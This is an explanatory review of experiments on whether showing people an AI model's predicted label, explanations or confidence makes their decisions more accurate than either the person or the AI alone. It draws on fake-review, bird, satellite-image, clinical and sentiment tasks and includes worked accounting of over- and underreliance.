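# Does showing people an AI's predicted label make their decisions more accurate?

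## What it means for a displayed prediction to help

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees a model's predicted answer for a case, called the predicted label, and then decides. A dermatologist may see that software has classed a mole as malignant, or a judge may see a risk score before ruling on bail. Researchers have run many experiments to test whether such help improves people's work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 106 of them from January 2020 to June 2023 alone. The same result can count as an improvement or a failure, depending on the baseline.

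### Three measurements on the same cases

Researchers usually start with a set of cases whose correct answers they already have, such as a mix of genuine and fake hotel reviews. People judge the cases without seeing any AI output, and "the human alone" refers to their accuracy. "The AI alone" is the accuracy that results from accepting the model's label on every case, which researchers can calculate without participants. "The assisted human" is a person who sees the AI's output and makes the final decision, and the term also refers to that person's accuracy. Many experimenters show more than the label, such as an explanation, which is extra information about why the model gave its label (highlighted words, for example), or a confidence display, which is a number or phrase indicating how likely the label is to be right.

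Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In augmentation, the assisted human is more accurate than the human alone. In complementarity, which they call synergy, the assisted human is more accurate than both the human alone and the AI alone. The baseline for complementarity varies between papers. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, for example, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) use the term for any improvement over the AI alone.

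It matters whether people with the AI's help are compared with people alone or with the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies that had reported benefits from AI explanations. In one, crowd workers guessed people's income category. They were right 65% of the time alone and 73% of the time with the AI's help, which is augmentation, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. In every study in the paper's table, the AI made people more accurate, but accepting its label on every case would have made them more accurate still. For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues picked cases on which the model was about as accurate as the participants, to leave more room for complementarity. The "AI alone" accuracy in a study like that therefore applies to the chosen cases, not to the model in general use.

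Neither baseline is the right one for every purpose. A company that could lawfully let the software decide ought to ask whether adding a person improves on it. Where a person has to decide in any case, for legal, ethical or safety reasons, Vaccaro and colleagues regard augmentation as a useful measure. (Their own pooled result splits along this line, with assisted people on average beating people alone but not the better of the two baselines.)

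Experimenters also have to choose whose judgments provide the human-alone figure. In a between-subject design, some participants judge without the label, others judge with it, and the researchers compare the group averages. In a within-subject design, the same people do both. This removes differences in skill between the groups, but practice and fatigue can affect the results, and people who see the same case twice may improve their answer without any help from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation in within-subject experiments (Hedges' g = 0.74) than in between-subject ones (g = 0.52). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so the design may not be the cause.

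Many within-subject experiments are sequential. The person answers, sees the label, and answers again, so researchers can see whether the answer changes. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may anchor on their own first guess. They use concurrent display instead, where the case and label appear together, because many real decisions have no separate human-only stage. With this design, researchers don't observe what the person would have answered alone.

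### Counting gains and losses

On a question with two possible answers, the person and the AI either agree or disagree, and when they disagree exactly one of them is right. If people keep any answer that the AI agrees with, then the disagreements alone decide whether the label helps. Four quantities describe them:

- *r* is the share of all cases where the person alone is right and the AI is wrong.
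- *s* is the share of all cases where the person alone is wrong and the AI is right.
- *a* is the rate at which the person accepts the AI's correct label in those disagreements.
- *w* is the rate at which the person accepts the AI's wrong label in those disagreements.

The label helps when the person is wrong, the AI is right and the person switches, which happens in a share *s·a* of all cases. It does harm when the person was right and switches to a wrong label, a share *r·w*. Hence:

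Gain over the human alone = *s·a − r·w*

The comparison with the AI alone runs the other way. The person adds something by holding out against a wrong label, and takes something away by refusing a correct one:

Gain over the AI alone = *r(1 − w) − s(1 − a)*

Complementarity requires both gains to be positive. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove an equivalent result and show that one of the two conditions is enough if we know whether the AI or the unaided person is more accurate. The first gain minus the second is *s − r*, the AI's accuracy minus the unaided person's. So if the AI is more accurate than the unaided person, an assisted person who outperforms the AI also outperforms the unaided person.

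Overreliance, measured by *w* in the accounting, is accepting the AI's label when it is wrong. Underreliance, measured by 1 − *a*, is rejecting the label when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a wider definition of overreliance that counts any acceptance of incorrect advice, including cases where the person would have made the same mistake unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, on the grounds that reliance can't be inferred when they agreed from the start. The literature also calls *a* "relative AI reliance" and 1 − *w* "relative self-reliance".

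Suppose a person who is right on 60% of cases sees labels from a model that is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, meaning that the person is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the model is wrong. Then *r* is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and *s* is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Suppose also that, when they disagree with the model, the person accepts half of the correct labels (*a* = 0.5) and 30% of the wrong ones (*w* = 0.3). The gain over the human alone is 0.32 × 0.5 − 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.124, which raises accuracy from 60% to 72.4%. The gain over the AI alone is 0.12 × 0.7 − 0.32 × 0.5 = −0.076, a loss of 7.6 points from 80%. The person improves a lot but would do better still by accepting every label. Even if they never accepted a wrong label, they would reach only 76%, still below the model's 80%, if they kept refusing half of the correct ones.

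In a second example the person is right on 80% of cases and the model on 70%, again with independent errors, so *r* is 0.24 and *s* is 0.14. With *a* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.2, the gain over the person alone is 0.07 − 0.048 = 0.022. Accuracy rises to 82.2%, higher than either the person or the model alone. If *w* is 0.3 instead, the loss term grows to 0.072 and accuracy falls to 79.8%, slightly worse than with no label. The break-even point is a *w* of about 0.29, so a modest increase in credulity can make this display harmful.

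If a person cannot tell good advice from bad, they accept both at the same rate, and their accuracy will be somewhere between their own unaided accuracy and the AI's. When the AI is more accurate than the person, this is enough to produce augmentation. Improvement over the human alone is therefore not evidence that people weighed the advice skillfully. Schoeffer and colleagues make a related point with an example in which the AI labels seven of ten cases correctly. A person who follows seven of the ten labels could be anywhere from 40% to 100% accurate, depending on which seven they follow.

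The other consequence is that if the person is wrong wherever the AI is wrong, *r* is zero, and even perfect judgement about when to follow the AI cannot make the assisted person more accurate than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the earlier studies were close to this case, because their models were so much more accurate than the people that the people may also have been wrong wherever the models were.

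### The same quantities in real data

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the same accounting, and they estimated its terms across ten data sets that include skin cancer, deepfake videos and news headlines. The AI disagreed and was right in 21% of cases, and people adopted its answer in 34% of those. It disagreed and was wrong in 13% of cases, and people kept their own correct answer in 80% of those. With these averages the formulas give a gain of roughly 4.5 points over the human alone and a shortfall of roughly 3.5 points against the AI alone. That is only a rough guide, since the data sets differ a lot. (Berger and colleagues also convert the two acceptance rates into signal detection measures, which separate the ability to tell good advice from bad from the general readiness to take it.)

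Campagner and colleagues give the full counts for seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final one. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for four of these studies. The colorectal study used a real AI tool, and the other three used simulated AI.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | *s* | *a* | *r* | *w* | Assisted human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
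| Heartbeat patterns (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 20.6% | 41% | 9.9% | 14% | 66.4% |
| Knee lesions (MRI) | 76.3% | 80.2% | 18.3% | 16% | 14.4% | 9% | 77.3% |
| Colorectal lesions (video) | 76.9% | 72.9% | 10.2% | 77% | 14.1% | 36% | 80.2% |
| Ulcerative colitis (video) | 82.6% | 80.0% | 12.0% | 34% | 14.6% | 22% | 84.2% |

In the ECG and MRI studies, as in the first worked example, the clinicians ended up between the two baselines. Complementarity failed in four of the seven studies, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues describe this as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes people less willing to correct it. In their own counts, however, the clinicians in those four studies accepted wrong advice in at most 16% of the disagreements and refused correct advice in at least 59%, which looks much more like underreliance. The sequential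 design may have encouraged this, since everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

### What the accounting assumes

The formulas rest on the assumption that people keep any answer the AI agrees with. Across the seven clinical studies, clinicians changed only about 3% of such answers, but even a few changes can matter when the gain is small. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians were 1.6 points more accurate with the AI than without it, and slightly more than half of that gain came from answers they changed although the AI had agreed with them. On a yes-or-no question, such a change goes against the AI's label, so perhaps this part of the gain came from looking at the case a second time. An exact count would add to both gains the share of cases where the person corrects an error the AI also made, minus the share where the person abandons a correct answer the AI also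 gave.

The accounting also assumes that seeing the label does not change how people examine the case. It treats each person as having their own opinion, which the label then confirms or contradicts, as happens in a sequential experiment. With concurrent display, someone who sees "no fracture" next to an X-ray may search it less thoroughly. In that case, *r* and *s*, which are taken from people working alone, no longer describe what the assisted person had in mind. The comparison of overall accuracy is still sound, but the division into accepted and rejected advice becomes guesswork.

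The worked examples assume that the person's and the AI's errors are independent, but the formulas do not require this. Real errors tend to overlap because some cases are hard for everybody. In the colorectal study, independent errors would have put *r* at about 21% of cases and *s* at about 17%. The actual figures were 14% and 10%, so the person and the AI each had fewer of the other's errors to correct than their accuracies suggest.

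When there are more than two possible answers, the assisted person may also settle on one that neither they nor the AI had proposed.

### Reasons for a human decider besides accuracy

Even when a model alone is more accurate than a person assisted by it, a human may still need to make the decision. Berger and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Society can also hold a human expert legally and ethically accountable in a way it cannot hold an algorithm. A hospital under such rules can compare its assisted doctors' accuracy with the AI's, but it cannot let the AI decide alone.

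Plain accuracy also counts every error the same, so a missed tumour counts no more than a needless follow-up scan. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in radiology or bail decisions it may be worth including people who prevent rare but very serious errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise the opposite worry, that complementarity can make an arrangement look better than it is. An inaccurate person and an inaccurate AI can achieve it by being only slightly more accurate together, a gain over a whole data set can hide higher error rates for one group of people, and the extra accuracy may not justify the time and attention it takes.

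Another reason, which concerns accuracy, is that a person may have information the model lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's standard illustration from the 1950s, a formula may predict quite reliably that a man will go to the cinema this week, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. People often have contextual information of this kind, according to the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025). This information increases *r*, the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong. An experiment can measure this benefit only if its participants know something the model doesn't, and crowd workers who read the same review text as the model have no such information.

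## Fake hotel reviews: a label that helps people who are guessing

Without help, crowd workers spot fake hotel reviews at about the rate of chance. When people are close to guessing, showing them a label can raise their accuracy a lot, even if they are bad at judging whether the label is right. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) compared nine displays on this task, from the review alone to a label with a statement of the model's accuracy.

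### The reviews, the model and the workers

The reviews came from a data set by the computer scientist Myle Ott and colleagues, which holds 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half are genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers wrote the other half about stays they had imagined. Lai and Tan trained their model on 80% of the reviews and kept the remaining 320 for the experiment. The model was a linear classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight towards "genuine" or "deceptive" and adds up the weights. This was a simple method even in 2018, but it classified 87% of the 320 reviews correctly.

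Lai and Tan recruited the participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They assigned 80 workers to each display, and each worker saw only one display. Each worker judged 20 reviews, and every review received five judgments per display. Workers earned 5 cents per review and another 2 cents for each correct answer. They started with three practice reviews in the same interface and saw the correct answer after each one. The label appeared together with the review.

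Workers without any help were right 51.1% of the time. *How fakes make it through* also describes earlier research in which people's success at recognising fake reviews barely differed from chance.

### Accuracy with each display

Some displays contained an explanation but no label. One highlighted the ten words with the largest weights, all in the same colour. Another used darker highlights for words with larger weights. The highlights did not show whether a word suggested a genuine or a deceptive review, because that would have revealed the label. A third display added two reviews from the training data, the most similar genuine one and the most similar deceptive one. Other displays combined the label with one of these explanations or with the sentence "It has an accuracy of approximately 87%."

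| Display | Accuracy | Followed correct labels | Followed wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 51.1% | | |
| Similar reviews, no label | 54.4% | | |
| Highlights in one colour, no label | 55.9% | | |
| Shaded highlights, no label | 57.6% | | |
| Label only | 61.9% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Label and random highlights | 69.3% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Label and similar reviews | 69.7% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
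| Label and shaded highlights | 72.5% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Label and stated accuracy | 74.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |
| AI alone | 87.0% | | |

Explanations without the label raised accuracy by at most 6.5 points, and the 3.3-point gain from showing similar reviews was not statistically significant. Lai and Tan suspect that the highlights would have had no effect without the practice reviews. One practice review was deceptive and had many highlighted uses of "my", and a worker reported looking for the same pattern afterwards.

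Showing the label alone raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, and adding the sentence about the model's accuracy raised it by another 12.7. Without that sentence, workers could judge the model only from the three practice reviews. Workers who saw the sentence also finished fastest, averaging 8.3 minutes compared with 11 across all nine displays, perhaps because some stopped reading the reviews closely.

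### More following, only slightly better judgment

With two possible answers, a worker is right either by following a correct label or by rejecting a wrong one. The model was right on 87% of the reviews, so:

Accuracy = 0.87 × (rate of following correct labels) + 0.13 × (1 − rate of following wrong labels)

For the label-only display, this gives 0.87 × 0.651 + 0.13 × 0.400 = 0.618. With stated accuracy, it gives 0.87 × 0.811 + 0.13 × 0.302 = 0.745. Both are within rounding of the measured accuracy. Compared with the label-only display, workers shown the stated accuracy gained 13.9 points by following more of the correct labels and lost 1.3 by following more of the wrong ones.

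Workers could have made most of this gain without being able to tell correct labels from incorrect ones. They followed 64.4% of labels when shown only the label and 79.6% when also shown the AI's stated accuracy. If they had followed labels at those rates regardless of whether the labels were correct, their accuracy would have been 60.7% and 71.9%. Following more labels therefore accounts for about 11 of the 12.7 points. The rest came from a wider gap between how often workers followed correct labels and how often they followed incorrect ones, which grew from 5.1 to 11.3 points.

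Lai and Tan conclude that people can "somewhat" tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In all five displays with a label, workers followed correct labels more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was significant in only two, the one that stated the model's accuracy and the one with random highlights. The model was wrong on about 42 of the 320 reviews, so each display has only about 210 judgments of wrong labels. The rates for wrong labels are therefore uncertain by several percentage points, and they all come from the same few reviews.

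These rates of following the label are higher than the earlier acceptance rates *a* and *w*, because a worker who ignores the label still agrees with it about half the time. Under the assumptions used in the earlier worked examples, *s* (worker wrong, model right) is about 42.5% and *r* (worker right, model wrong) is about 6.6%. By this estimate, workers who saw only the label accepted roughly 29% of the corrections they needed and 22% of the changes that would make a right answer wrong. Workers who also saw a stated accuracy for the model accepted roughly 61% and 41%.

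So the model's labels included more than six useful corrections for every harmful one. Showing them would have lowered accuracy only if workers had been more than six times as likely to accept a harmful correction as a useful one. People who are guessing have few correct answers to lose on the cases that a model this accurate gets wrong.

### Random highlights and false accuracy statements

As a check on the explanations, Lai and Tan highlighted as many words as in the real display but picked them at random, so the highlights carried no information about the model's reasons. Workers still followed the label more often with random highlights (73.4% of the time) than when they saw the label alone (64.4%). With real highlights, they followed it 78.7% of the time.

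Workers followed the label 73.4% of the time with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. Lai and Tan take this significant difference as evidence that people got something from the real highlights beyond a placebo effect. That is doubtful, because replacing random highlights with real ones raised the following of correct labels by 4.9 points and of wrong labels by 8.2, though the second figure comes from the small set of wrong labels and may be partly chance. The real highlights made the label more persuasive, but there is no sign that they helped workers notice when it was wrong. Adding random highlights to the bare label raised accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 10.6 for real highlights.

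Lai and Tan also gave some workers a false figure for the model's accuracy. The labels were unchanged, and 87% of them were correct.

| Statement shown with the label | Labels followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 61.9% |
| "50%" | 74.5% | 70.1% |
| "50%", with "correct 5 out of 10 times" | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| "60%" | 76.9% | 72.7% |
| "60%", with the matching frequency | 74.3% | 69.6% |
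| "70%" | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| "87%" (true) | 79.6% | 74.6% |

When a question has two equally likely answers, a label that is right half the time is no better than a guess. Yet workers who were told the model was 50% accurate followed its labels 10 percentage points more often than workers who were told nothing about its accuracy. Lai and Tan connect this to earlier findings that many people, including doctors, have trouble interpreting numbers and acting on them. It may also be that any accuracy figure leads people to think somebody has tested the tool. Stating the 50% figure as a frequency removed most of the effect. Workers who saw it in that form did not differ significantly, in how often they followed the labels or in their own accuracy, from workers who saw no accuracy statement. Using a frequency made much less difference when the stated accuracy was 60%.

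The false statements improved the workers' accuracy only because the model was much more accurate than the workers were told. If the model had been right half the time, the same extra trust would not have made them more accurate.

Workers did follow the label more often as its stated accuracy rose. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach studied the same question in large randomized experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, measuring trust partly by how often people changed their prediction to match the model's. They found that both stated and observed accuracy can affect trust, according to a later summary in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021).

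### Performance, agency and the distance to 87%

Lai and Tan arranged their displays on a spectrum from full human agency, where people decide entirely on their own, to full automation. They did not want automation for this kind of task. They think a government should not have the authority to block information automatically, and they cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a risk score should not determine whether an offender goes to prison. They found a trade-off between accuracy and human agency, since people were most accurate with the displays that pushed them hardest towards the model's answer. They suggest that explanations can reduce this trade-off, because people who saw the label with highlights were almost as accurate as people who saw the label with the model's stated accuracy (72.5% against 74.6%), without being told explicitly that the model was good.

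The highlights may not have preserved much agency, since workers followed the label 78.7% of the time with highlights and 79.6% with stated accuracy. The trade-off between agency and accuracy also comes largely from the task. When people do no better than chance and the model is right 87% of the time, following the label more often is nearly the only way to become more accurate. People with knowledge of their own could become more accurate by rejecting the label when it is wrong.

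Workers' accuracy was well below 87% with every display, so the average worker would have earned a larger bonus by always copying the label. With the best display, workers rejected 18.9% of the correct labels, which lowered their accuracy by 16.4 points compared with the AI alone. Rejecting some of the wrong labels raised it by 3.9 points. This underreliance persisted even after workers had read that the model was 87% accurate. To match the model, a worker who never let a wrong label change a correct answer would still have had to accept about 84% of the correct labels that would have fixed a mistake.

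A review site that filtered automatically would therefore lose about 12 points of accuracy by handing the decision to these workers. Compared with no help, the display raised accuracy by 23.5 points, about two-thirds of the gain from copying every label. A gain that large depends on a strong model, and a later fake-review experiment used one with only 73% accuracy. Other researchers have since re-analysed the judgments Lai and Tan collected.

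### Teaching people the patterns first

Lai and Tan thought the explanations might have had so little effect because workers had hardly any training in reading them. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested this in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* by giving workers a tutorial before the same task. The title refers to one of the model's less obvious patterns, in which the word "Chicago" counts towards "deceptive" because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places.

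Lai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of task. In "emulating" tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs, people supply the correct answers and the model learns to imitate them. In "discovering" tasks, such as spotting fake reviews or predicting crime, the correct answer doesn't depend on the opinion of the person judging, and a model may find patterns that people don't know about. People need more help with discovering tasks, but they are less able to check that help.

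Some workers read a list of rules drawn from published research, for example that genuine reviews contain more detail about the size and position of things. Others judged ten example reviews and, after each one, saw the correct answer and the model's label, with the important words coloured green for genuine or red for deceptive. In the first experiment, 480 workers then judged 20 reviews without any help during the task. Accuracy was 54.6% without a tutorial, 60.4% after the rules and 59.2% after both rules and examples, according to slides by Lai and colleagues. Workers did no better with examples that an algorithm picked to cover the model's patterns than with random ones.

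Workers liked the tutorials more than these results justify. About 90% of those who got both rules and examples called the tutorial useful. But in earlier interviews, all 12 participants who had seen the examples were confused about why particular words suggested that a review was fake or genuine, and one could not find "a rhyme or reason" for it.

In the second experiment another 480 workers all took the combined tutorial and then had different kinds of live help. The accuracy of the main groups was:

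- 60.4% with no live help
- 57.8% with highlights in a single hue
- 70.7% with red and green highlights
- 74% with red and green highlights, the label, the rules and the model's accuracy

The difference between the last two groups was not significant. Lai and colleagues conclude that after a tutorial people can do about as well from coloured highlights as from the label, and so keep more agency. But coloured highlights from a linear model nearly give away the label. The model adds up the weights of the words, so a reader who sees that most of the ten heaviest words are red can usually infer the label. Lai and Tan left the direction of the weights out of their first experiment for this reason. The best accuracy was also no higher than in the first study, where workers saw only three practice reviews.

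Of the 320 workers whose live help included coloured highlights, 26 were more accurate than the model on the 20 reviews they judged, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. This gives Lai and colleagues some hope that people and AI together can outperform the AI alone. But with only 20 reviews per person, some workers would beat the model by luck alone.

A third experiment compared highlights from the linear model with highlights from BERT, a neural language model released in 2018. BERT was more accurate than the linear model, at 90.9% against 86.3%, but its highlights were less useful to people. After a tutorial, workers were right 72.8% of the time with coloured highlights from the linear model and 64.9% with the better of two kinds of highlights from BERT. These workers never saw the label, so the experiment compares how well people could interpret the two models' highlights. Training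 mattered more here than in the first experiment. For workers who saw the linear model's highlights, the tutorial raised accuracy by almost nine points, from 64.1%.

### Cases unlike the training data

The 87% figure comes from conditions that favoured the model. Lai and Tan divided the reviews at random, so the test reviews were about the same hotels as the training reviews. In a review of a New York hotel, the word "Chicago" might appear in a genuine comparison between cities, and a person could notice that the model's pattern no longer applied. Liu and colleagues tested whether people contribute more when cases are unfamiliar to the model in this way.

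Liu and colleagues used three other tasks for this. In the first, crowd workers predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in the second, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Both tasks gave them seven facts about the defendant, such as age and prior arrests. In the third, workers read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options. The researchers trained linear models on older defendants and longer biographies, then tested people and models on both familiar cases and unfamiliar ones (younger defendants, shorter biographies). Each task had 1,296 participants, divided among six combinations of training and live help.

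| Task | Human alone, familiar | AI alone, familiar | Human alone, unfamiliar | AI alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, participants were less accurate than the model in every task, with or without help. The gap narrowed on unfamiliar cases, but assisted participants did not reliably outperform the model in any task. They were still clearly less accurate on biographies, and their few small leads on the defendant tasks were not statistically significant.

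Much of the narrowing came from the model getting worse. In the release task its accuracy fell by 13.4 points, which left it slightly less accurate than people who had no help. Participants in that task agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases, but so did participants who never saw a prediction, so the drop in agreement can't be attributed to better judgment of the advice.

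Liu and colleagues also let some participants change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. These participants were no more accurate than those shown fixed highlights, and no less likely to accept wrong labels. On the defendant tasks, they still rated the help as more useful, and they were more likely to name demographic details among the facts that had influenced them most (age in the release task, race and sex in the reoffending task).

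Seeing the label with highlights raised accuracy on biographies compared with no help, but no form of help made a detectable difference on either defendant task. A likely reason is how much more accurate the model was than unaided people on each task. The gap was 36 points for the fake reviews and 21 for familiar biographies, but only 5 to 8 for familiar defendants. Someone who copies every label gains the whole gap. People who follow only some labels, and follow wrong ones nearly as readily as correct ones, gain only part of it. When the gap is a few points, that partial gain may be too small for an experiment to detect.

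## Birds, satellite images and book reviews: the same display on different tasks

The fake-review, defendant and biography tasks used different models, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in benefit came from the people and how much from the AI. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran three tasks with the same interface, pool of crowd workers and AI accuracy. The assisted people outperformed both baselines in only one.

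### One AI accuracy, three tasks

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 workers to judge the Chicago hotel reviews that Lai and Tan had used, sort satellite photographs into ten kinds of scene, or identify birds from ten species. Each person did one task and judged 30 cases with one of three displays: no AI, the AI's label, or the label with occasional warnings. There were 25 people for each display on each task.

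The researchers chose the labels themselves instead of using a model's predictions. Every participant saw 22 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, an accuracy of 73%, but was told that the AI was 90% accurate. One wrong label was among the 20 ordinary cases, and the other seven were among ten cases from two groups that served as the AI's weak spots. For the reviews, these groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For the satellite images, one group was clouds and glaciers and the other was meadows and golf courses. For the birds, one group was two species of wren and the other was two species of woodpecker.

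The warnings, which Cabrera and colleagues call behavior descriptions, appeared on these ten cases. They gave the AI's accuracy on cases of that kind (40% for one group, 20% for the other) or the rate at which it confused the two classes.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Label with warnings | Label without warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | No significant gain |
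| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | No significant gain, worse on woodpeckers |
| Satellite images | About 90% | 73% | No significant gain | No significant gain |

Vaccaro and colleagues quote the percentages for reviews and birds in their meta-analysis as the results of the "human-AI system". These percentages appear to come from the display with warnings. For that display, Cabrera and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the gain over unaided people of 6 to 22 points on reviews and 0 to 16 points on birds. The midpoints, 14 and 8 points, fit the rises from 55% to 69% on reviews and, within rounding, from 81% to 90% on birds.

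The label without warnings produced no significant overall gain in accuracy on any task. This is weak evidence that it had no effect, because each group had only about 23 people after exclusions, so the study could easily have missed a gain of several points. The label did raise accuracy on all three tasks in the 20 ordinary cases, where 95% of the labels were correct. The gain was roughly 13 points for reviews and 4 or 5 for satellite images.

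### Do people who are good at a task know when to overrule the AI?

Vaccaro and colleagues use the book reviews and the birds to illustrate a pattern in their data. People assisted by an AI tended to outperform both people alone and the AI alone when people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The researchers suggest that people who are more accurate than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it and when to trust themselves.

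The accounting formula gives this some support. If errors are independent, the person is right and the AI wrong on about 15% of the fake-review cases (*r*), and the person is wrong and the AI right on about 33% (*s*). People could then have achieved the 14-point gain without telling correct labels from wrong ones, by accepting 76% of the labels they disagreed with.

For the birds, *r* is about 22% and *s* about 14%, so accepting labels indiscriminately would have lowered accuracy. To gain 9 points, people had to accept at least 65% of the correct labels that would have fixed a mistake and at most 23% of the wrong labels that would have replaced a correct answer. These figures are rough, because with ten species the person and the AI can both be wrong in different ways, but the participants were clearly telling correct labels from wrong ones.

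But the display had helped them do it, because seven of the eight wrong labels came with a warning. Without the warnings, people who saw the label did significantly worse on the woodpeckers than people who had no AI. The unaided group could tell the two species apart fairly well, so the label-only group presumably could too and followed wrong labels anyway. That counts against the idea that people who are good at a task are also good at overruling the AI.

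The satellite task fits the idea better. Unaided people were right about 90% of the time, so *r* was about 24% and *s* only about 7%, and accepting every label would have lowered their accuracy by about 17 points. People who saw the label without warnings did not do significantly worse than unaided people, either overall or on the AI's weak spots. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that these people noticed and fixed the AI's errors unprompted. Perhaps the relevant skill is specific to the case. Someone who is sure that a picture shows a glacier will not accept "cloud", but someone who is only fairly sure of a woodpecker's species may accept the wrong one.

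The fake reviews show that knowing when the AI is unreliable may not be enough either. With two possible answers, a label that is right 20% of the time is useful, because the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed every label that came with a warning and accepted the rest would have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews, or 87%. Participants who saw the same labels and warnings reached 69%, and on the reviews with warnings their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who had no AI. Nearly all their gain came from the reviews without warnings. Cabrera and colleagues think the AI seemed more reliable on those reviews once people knew which group its errors belonged to.

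The pattern in the meta-analysis could also arise without any difference in discernment. When the person is more accurate than the AI, complementarity requires *a*/*w* to exceed *r*/*s*. When the AI is more accurate, it requires (1 − *w*)/(1 − *a*) to exceed *s*/*r*. With Berger and colleagues' average acceptance rates (*a* = 34%, *w* = 20%), the first ratio is 1.7 and the second only 1.2.

Suppose a person with these habits is right on 80% of cases and the AI on 75%, with independent errors. With the AI's help, the person gains about 1 point and is more accurate than either alone. If the person is right on 75% and the AI on 80%, the same habits leave the assisted person about 1 point below the AI. Part of the pattern may come from people's reluctance to change their minds, which keeps them close to their own accuracy. This works well when they are more accurate than the AI and badly when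 they are less accurate.

Attitudes may matter as well as skill. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), participants reviewed suggestions from an AI, and their existing attitude to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptical participants caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants also made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference.

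### When people and the AI are about equally good

The AI was much more accurate than people in the review task and much less accurate in the satellite task. Bansal and colleagues instead chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Crowd workers decided whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The LSAT questions had four options and took about a minute each, compared with 17 seconds for a review. The labels came from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

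Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 per display remained after a screening test. Everyone who saw a label also saw the model's confidence in it, and everyone learned the correct answer after each case. Participants earned money for each correct answer, plus a bonus in the review tasks for accuracy above 90%. They could not earn that bonus by always copying the label, because the model was right on only 84% of the reviews.

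| Task | Cases | AI alone | Human alone in pilot | Relative gain from label with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 84% | 87% | 8.5% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 84% | 85% | 2.2% |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 65% | 67% | 20.1% |

The last column gives the gain as a share of unaided accuracy in the main experiment, not in percentage points. On beer reviews, unaided workers were right 82% of the time, somewhat less than in the pilot, while workers who saw the AI's label and confidence were right 89% of the time. On all three tasks, every assisted group was more accurate on average than both the unaided workers and the AI.

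On the beer reviews, people had to tell correct labels from wrong ones to get this result. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, *r* was about 13% and *s* about 15%, so people who accepted correct and wrong labels equally often could have gained at most 2 points. To gain 7, they had to accept correct labels, in cases they would otherwise have got wrong, at a rate nearly 40 points higher than wrong labels. If the errors overlapped more than they would by chance, the difference had to be even larger.

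The confidence display may have made this possible. Bansal and colleagues divided the 50 reviews at the model's median confidence, which was about 89%. In the more confident half, 24 of the 25 labels were correct, compared with 18 of 25 in the other half. A worker could have copied the high-confidence labels and ignored the rest. If they judged the low-confidence reviews with 82% accuracy on their own, they would have been right on about 44.5 of the 50 reviews, or 89%, which matches the measured average. Some workers described such a rule: "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." (Marvin was the AI's name in the interface.) But only 22% of the workers whose comments the researchers analysed mentioned using the confidence figure, so this can't be the whole explanation.

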